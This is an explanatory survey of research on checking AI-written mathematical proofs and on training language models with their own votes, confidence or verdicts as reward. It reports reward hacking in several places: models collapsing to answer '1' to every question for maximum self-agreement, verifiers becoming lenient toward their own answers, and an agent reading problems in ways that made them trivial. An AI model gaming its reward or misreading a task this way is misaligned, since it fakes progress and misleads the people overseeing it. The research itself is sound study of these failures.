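Someone has to compare the formal theorem in OpenAI's proof with the official problem. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that holds the Lean files, describes the main theorem as showing that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. A reader who trusts Lean can skip the proof but still has to check that the formal definitions of terms such as "smooth" and "solution" mean what they should, which is far less work than checking the whole argument. OpenAI's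 announcement says that the result settles two of the official versions of the problem, but it doesn't say who made the comparison.

Aletheia's results on the Erdős problems show how much can depend on the statement being proved. If the team had translated all 200 graded solutions into Lean, along with the problem statements as Aletheia interpreted them, the check would have rejected the 137 flawed solutions. It would have passed the 63 technically correct ones, but 50 of those answered the wrong question. Sometimes Aletheia had interpreted a technical term in an unintended way, often one that made the problem trivial. In other cases the error was in the database or in Erdős's own writing. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a fairly difficult question, but outside experts pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in the paper where it appeared.

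Writing the formal statement in advance would have prevented some of these misreadings, because the agent could not have chosen an easier interpretation. It would not have helped when the source itself was wrong. It also can't establish whether a result is new, and Feng and colleagues spent longer investigating that than checking whether the proofs were correct.

Better provers can help to find bad statements. A reader of *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) pointed out in a comment that statements are easier to test and revise when proofs take less effort to produce. Olšák's short proofs helped to expose the faulty version of Navier–Stokes, because a problem that has resisted mathematicians for decades should not have a solution a few lines long. A short proof of an obscure conjecture is weaker evidence that the statement is wrong, since it may be short only because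 nobody had tried very hard to prove the conjecture.

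## Training a model on its own verdicts

DeepSeek replaced its experts with automatic labeling only after it had trained the verifier on the experts' scores. A model can also be trained on its own verdicts without experts, answer keys or proof checkers at any stage. It answers a set of questions, judges its own answers, and trains on the ones it rates highest, then repeats the process with its updated weights. If this worked indefinitely, a developer could keep improving a model with only questions and computing power.

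### What self-training can and can't add

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data can't increase the information the data carries about its source. A model's knowledge of the world is in its weights, and the text it writes comes from those weights plus random sampling. Training on that text therefore can't add a fact that the weights lacked. If a model has never learned the score of a basketball game, it can't find out by writing 100 guesses and grading them.

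But the theorem ignores the cost of computation. The factors of 2,491 follow from the rules of arithmetic, so telling them to someone who knows the rules adds no information in this sense. It can still save them a lot of work. A model might find 47 × 53 by trying one prime after another but be unable to give the factors immediately. If it trains on the result of the long calculation, its next version may answer at once. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe self-improvement this way, as extracting "hidden knowledge" that is already in the model but hard to reach. (They are not the team that tested intrinsic self-correction.)

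The argument needs two qualifications. The questions come from outside the model, and a well-chosen set provides information about which skills to practice. The theorem also sets only an upper limit on information, so self-training can destroy some, for example if the model stops producing a rare right answer.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as "sharpening", which is any process that shifts a model toward responses with higher self-reward. A self-reward is any score a model can give its own response without outside help, such as a grade it writes, the share of its other samples that agree, or the probability it assigns to the response.

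Their proofs use probability as the self-reward. A language model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case. This is a complexity-theoretic gap between checking and producing, but the model checks only the probability it assigns to the response, not whether the response is right.

One way to sharpen a model is to sample many responses to each question and train on the most probable one. Another is reinforcement learning, with the log of the original probability as the reward and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The best possible result is then

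new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, this squares each probability and rescales the results. If a model gives three responses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the sharpened model gives them 78%, 20% and 2% of the time.

The main theorems concern how many samples this takes. The key quantity is one divided by the probability of the model's top response, averaged over questions. If the top response has a 10% chance on half of the questions and a 1% chance on the other half, the average is 55. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this average. Training on the best of many samples comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can need far fewer, but the proof requires the model to have a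 simple enough structure.

The theorems establish when training will make a model favor its own top response, but whether that response is right depends on the model and the task. In the experiments, right responses tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples beat a single random sample for every model and task tested. It did not always beat greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most likely next token at each step, partly because choosing by probability favored short responses with too little reasoning.

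Training on the chosen responses raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy on MATH by 19% relative to greedy decoding, but by only 2% on GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the choice of when to stop training probably relied on known answers.

### Two or three useful rounds

Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of judging and training with four Qwen-1.5 models ranging from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. On GSM8K, each model reasoned about its answers, gave yes-or-no verdicts, and trained on the results. The self-gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. Larger models had shown larger relative gaps in a single round, but they did not improve for more rounds.

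With multiple-choice verdicts, the gap for the 7B model almost vanished after one round. These verdicts tended to push the accuracy on each question close to 0% or 100% immediately, so the next round had few differences between answers to use.

Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small k, as it should if the model is improving, but fell for large k, so the model had stopped producing some right answers that it used to produce occasionally. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to recognize rare right answers and settles on wrong ones instead.

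Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, offer a mathematical description of this leveling off. They measure ability by uncertainty, which is lower when the model gives its responses higher probability. The solver's uncertainty S comes from single responses. The verifier's uncertainty V comes from responses that the model selects from several samples, using its own grades and probabilities. Both fall during training at rates that depend on the gap between them:

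dS/dt = −αE and dV/dt = −βE

Here E increases with the gap S − V, and α is larger than β, so the solver catches up. If E is proportional to the gap, the gap shrinks exponentially, and both quantities approach

(αV₀ − βS₀) / (α − β)

where S₀ and V₀ are the starting values. With α = 3, β = 1, S₀ = 0.6 and V₀ = 0.4, the limit is 0.3. The solver ends up better than the verifier was at the start, because the verifier also improves. (The full model allows part of the gap to remain.)

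Exponential curves fitted Phi-4-mini's uncertainty well over ten passes through the data. Its accuracy on the training questions rose from 30.3% to 45.1% for MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% for GSM8K. Replacing some of the selected responses with ones from the much stronger DeepSeek-V3 changed the final accuracy of the two models tested by between −0.8 and +3.4 points on average. The timing of these replacements made little difference.

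A good fit only weakly supports the theory, because an exponential curve fits most quantities that fall quickly and then level off. Uncertainty is also a risky proxy for ability, because it falls whether a model becomes confidently right or confidently wrong. The equations therefore can't predict when the training loop will start to do harm.

### How a vote can raise accuracy and lose answers

The simplest verdict for a model to train on is its own majority vote. The model writes a batch of answers to each question, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. In the analysis by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, if training reached its optimum in every round, each round would multiply the odds of the majority answer by a constant, e^(1/β), where β again sets the penalty for changing the model. Real training moves only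 part of the way toward that optimum in each step.

Suppose that the constant is 2. On question A, the model's most common answer is right and appears 40% of the time. On question B, the most common answer is wrong and also appears 40% of the time, while the right answer appears 30% of the time. If the votes always find the most common answer, the results are as follows:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
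|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, question A | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% |
| Right answers, question B | 30% | 21% | 14% | 8% |
| Average accuracy | 35% | 39% | 43% | 46% |
| Average coverage with 8 samples | 96% | 93% | 85% | 74% |

Average accuracy rises in every round even though question B keeps getting worse. Coverage falls because the model gives the right answer to question B less and less often, which would also explain the pattern Song et al. found. He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes, the model ends up giving that answer every time. In this example, accuracy would approach 50%, the same as a majority vote would have scored before training.

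*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that questions like B are common in complex reasoning, where the majority answer may reflect a systematic mistake. The vote also discards any information in the minority answers.

### Training on the test questions

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes test-time reinforcement learning, which uses majority votes to train a model on test questions without the answer key. The model writes 64 answers to each question for the vote and trains on 32 of them.

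| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% | 40.2% | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% | 24.0% | 55.8% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 10.0% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8% | 0% | 40.8% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B (reasoning) | 51.7% | 69.2% | 89.6% | 90.9% |

Zuo and colleagues report that trained models can score higher with a single answer than the original model did with a majority vote. That would be impossible in the example above, where each question's majority answer is fixed. But a model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one question can change its answers to others, including which answer wins the vote. On problems from the AMC, another American mathematics contest, the accuracy of both single answers and the majority vote rose during training.

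He and colleagues, several of whom had worked on TTRL, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's original answer, whether right or wrong. To test whether training on one problem affects another, they trained the model on problems where its most confident answers were mostly wrong, and it began to solve two other problems it had previously failed. They had chosen a favorable test, because these were two of the few problems the model had also learned to solve when trained on them directly. Still, the result shows that a model can get better at one problem by practicing a wrong answer to another.

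The benefit is smaller when the untrained model's answers are also combined by majority vote. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) compared majority votes before and after this kind of training and found only limited gains. Much of the benefit of test-time training is that single answers become about as good as a vote, which saves computation for anyone who will ask the same kind of question many times.

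### When every answer becomes 1

Shafayat and colleagues also used the majority vote as a reward on larger training sets and tested the models on held-out problems. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote 32 answers to each question. When trained on 12,000 MATH problems or on 919 older AIME problems, it improved about as much as a copy trained with the real answers. Its peak accuracy on the held-out problems was roughly double that of the original model.

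The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with the real answers, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model was answering 1 to every problem. When asked how many positive perfect squares less than 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1, though the right answer is 8. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

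The training failed because a model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward without solving anything. The reward rose sharply as accuracy fell, so someone who could see only the model's own verdicts would have thought that training was going better than ever.

This differs from question B, where a wrong answer that was already popular takes over, because the answer 1 had not been the most common answer to most questions. Training on one question affects the model's answers to the others, so it could learn a single habit that was rewarded on every question.

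### Attempts to prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Stopping early. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so a small set of problems with known answers is enough to choose when to stop. They used 1% of DAPO.
- Fixing the labels. The original model votes once on each question, and the training uses those votes throughout. This kept training stable and worked about as well as updating the votes. The answer 1 no longer earns a reward unless the original model chose it, but questions with a wrong majority still get worse.
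- Using easier questions. The model trained on only the third of the questions where its answers agreed most. It didn't collapse in three passes through the data, and it did about as well as training with real answers on the whole set.

Only the first of the three remedies needs an outside checker, and a small one is enough. The third may only delay the collapse, because the model soon agreed with itself about 90% of the time on the easy questions and had little left to learn from them.

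He et al. searched more widely for a way to keep training stable, varying the settings of five methods that derive rewards from votes or confidence. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and the most stable configuration lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the DAPO dataset. The size of the training set mattered more than these settings. Over 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. A model can memorize its answers to a few dozen problems without changing much else, which is probably why test-time training on the 30 problems of an AIME doesn't collapse.

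Other researchers try to correct the votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and marks some answers as wrong to narrow the search. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers before the vote, so a popular mistake can lose, but the tool adds information from outside the model. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* described the field as still lacking a formal account of when a model's own labels are reliable.

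### Rewarding confidence

A model can also train on its confidence, without any vote. Intuitor, the best-known such method, uses a score called self-certainty. The score measures how far the model's probabilities at each token are from being spread evenly over the vocabulary, averaged over the response. It is high when the model strongly favors a few tokens at each step.

He et al. compared self-certainty with majority voting and three other confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Performance declined most slowly with self-certainty and voting. One of the other rewards multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, which favors short answers, so the model learned to write very little. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token response scores 35% and a 100-token response scores 0.003%. The other two rewards were based on average uncertainty and led the model to repeat itself, because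 a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

### How much of the gain is format

Some of the gains from label-free training come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. A grading program has to find the final answer in a response, and base models often put it in the wrong place. In the first round of training by Song and colleagues, the accuracy of the 7B and 14B models rose by more than their self-gaps could explain. The excess came from answers that were already right before training but in the wrong format. Training on votes also improves formatting, since a response normally gets no reward if the program can't extract its answer.

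In one test, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems where its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers it trained on were right, but it still improved on AIME and AMC problems. These gains can't have come from learning which answers were correct. The model may have learned formatting, or learned to give its most likely answer more often, which helps on other problems where that answer is right.

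The results also depend on the base model. Most of the largest gains come from the Qwen family. With majority-vote rewards on DAPO, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B broke down by step 40, while Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted until about step 200. A version of the Qwen model already trained on a reasoning model's solutions remained stable throughout. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) reports that label-free training helped the 7B Qwen2.5 model but not the 0.5B one.

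He and colleagues found that, across seven models, those that took longer to break down under label-free training also gained more from ordinary training with real answers. They recommend using the breakdown point to pick a base model because measuring it takes little compute. They also say that measuring it requires no known answers, but they define it as the step where fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate, and checking that does require them.

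Format is unlikely to explain all of the gains. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B had already learned how to solve problems from a reasoning model's examples, and TTRL still raised its AIME score by 17.5 points. But that is only about five more problems solved, and the model was trained on the same problems it was tested on.

### Written verdicts as the reward

Votes and confidence scores measure what a model tends to answer. Asking the model to check an answer could give it a more independent signal, at least where checking is easy. He et al. tried this on the Countdown number puzzle. The model wrote an expression, judged it under a separate prompt, and trained on its own verdict.

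Accuracy rose well above what the confidence reward achieved. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model learned to exploit its own leniency, but they then recovered, and the model kept getting better at the puzzle. An instruction-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B went from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version improved with one checking prompt and failed with another.

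This is the best evidence here for a closed loop that depends on checking being easier than producing. Countdown is close to an ideal case, though, because a check takes only a few lines of arithmetic of a kind common in the model's training data. He et al. classify this reward as external, alongside rewards from compilers and proof checkers. But training a model against a compiler doesn't change what the compiler accepts, whereas a model's verdicts can become more lenient during training, as the dip at step 200 shows.

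Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, compared several ways of filtering a model's solutions over five rounds of training on GSM8K. Accuracy collapsed with no filter and plateaued when the filter kept every solution with a correct final answer. When an automatic check on each step rejected about 34% of those solutions as lucky guesses, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 91.0%. The method requires a reliable automatic check on the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that a model could keep improving for five rounds using only its own judgment.

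### The references behind self-trained verification

In Wu and Raghunathan's self-trained verification, the verifier learns from a copy of itself that is given reference solutions, so it doesn't rely only on its own judgment. This works because Qwen3-8B, when given a correct solution, can often find a flaw in its own that it would otherwise miss. Training also rewards the verifier when its verdict agrees with the known answer.

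On science questions that Qwen3-8B had never solved in its initial attempts, the score was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% in a loop with the untrained verifier, and 21.0% with the trained verifier. Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator to use the feedback, starting from a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows the generator's accuracy on hard mathematics problems.

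| Generator's training | First answer | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| With its own untrained feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The middle row comes closest to self-training, and most of the improvement there came from the model's own comments. The comments helped the model explore, but in all three rows the answer key determined which of its attempts were reinforced. In loops where the untrained verifier's verdicts determined when to stop, the verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat.

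### Problems the model never solves

Voting can't help if none of the samples is right. A model might still improve if it could recognize good reasoning that it can't produce. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, a 2026 pilot study, tested this on 51 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B had failed on all 1,024 attempts. The criteria were fixed in advance, including a rule for when to abandon the project. The model failed every criterion for a usable advantage in judging, and the researchers canceled a planned experiment with a 7B model.

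They then made a much broader claim, that this whole class of models had hit a ceiling. In 17 further measurements on models of up to 72 billion parameters, they compared the probability a model assigned to a fixed final answer after sound reasoning and after corrupted reasoning, and found almost no difference. A reviewer noticed that the corrupted versions still contained that answer, so a model could give it a high probability without using the reasoning.

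Four follow-up tests partly refuted the claim. At every size the researchers rechecked, models did respond to the quality of the reasoning, and instruction training made their yes-or-no verdicts five times as discriminating. On every problem, there was also a measurable signal exactly where the researchers had corrupted the reasoning.

The original negative result still stands, but it covers only one small base model and one set of very hard problems. The follow-up tests do not settle whether training could use these signals. Noticing an error planted in a sound solution is also easier than building a sound solution from 1,024 failed attempts, and the pilot provides no evidence that a model can build one that way.
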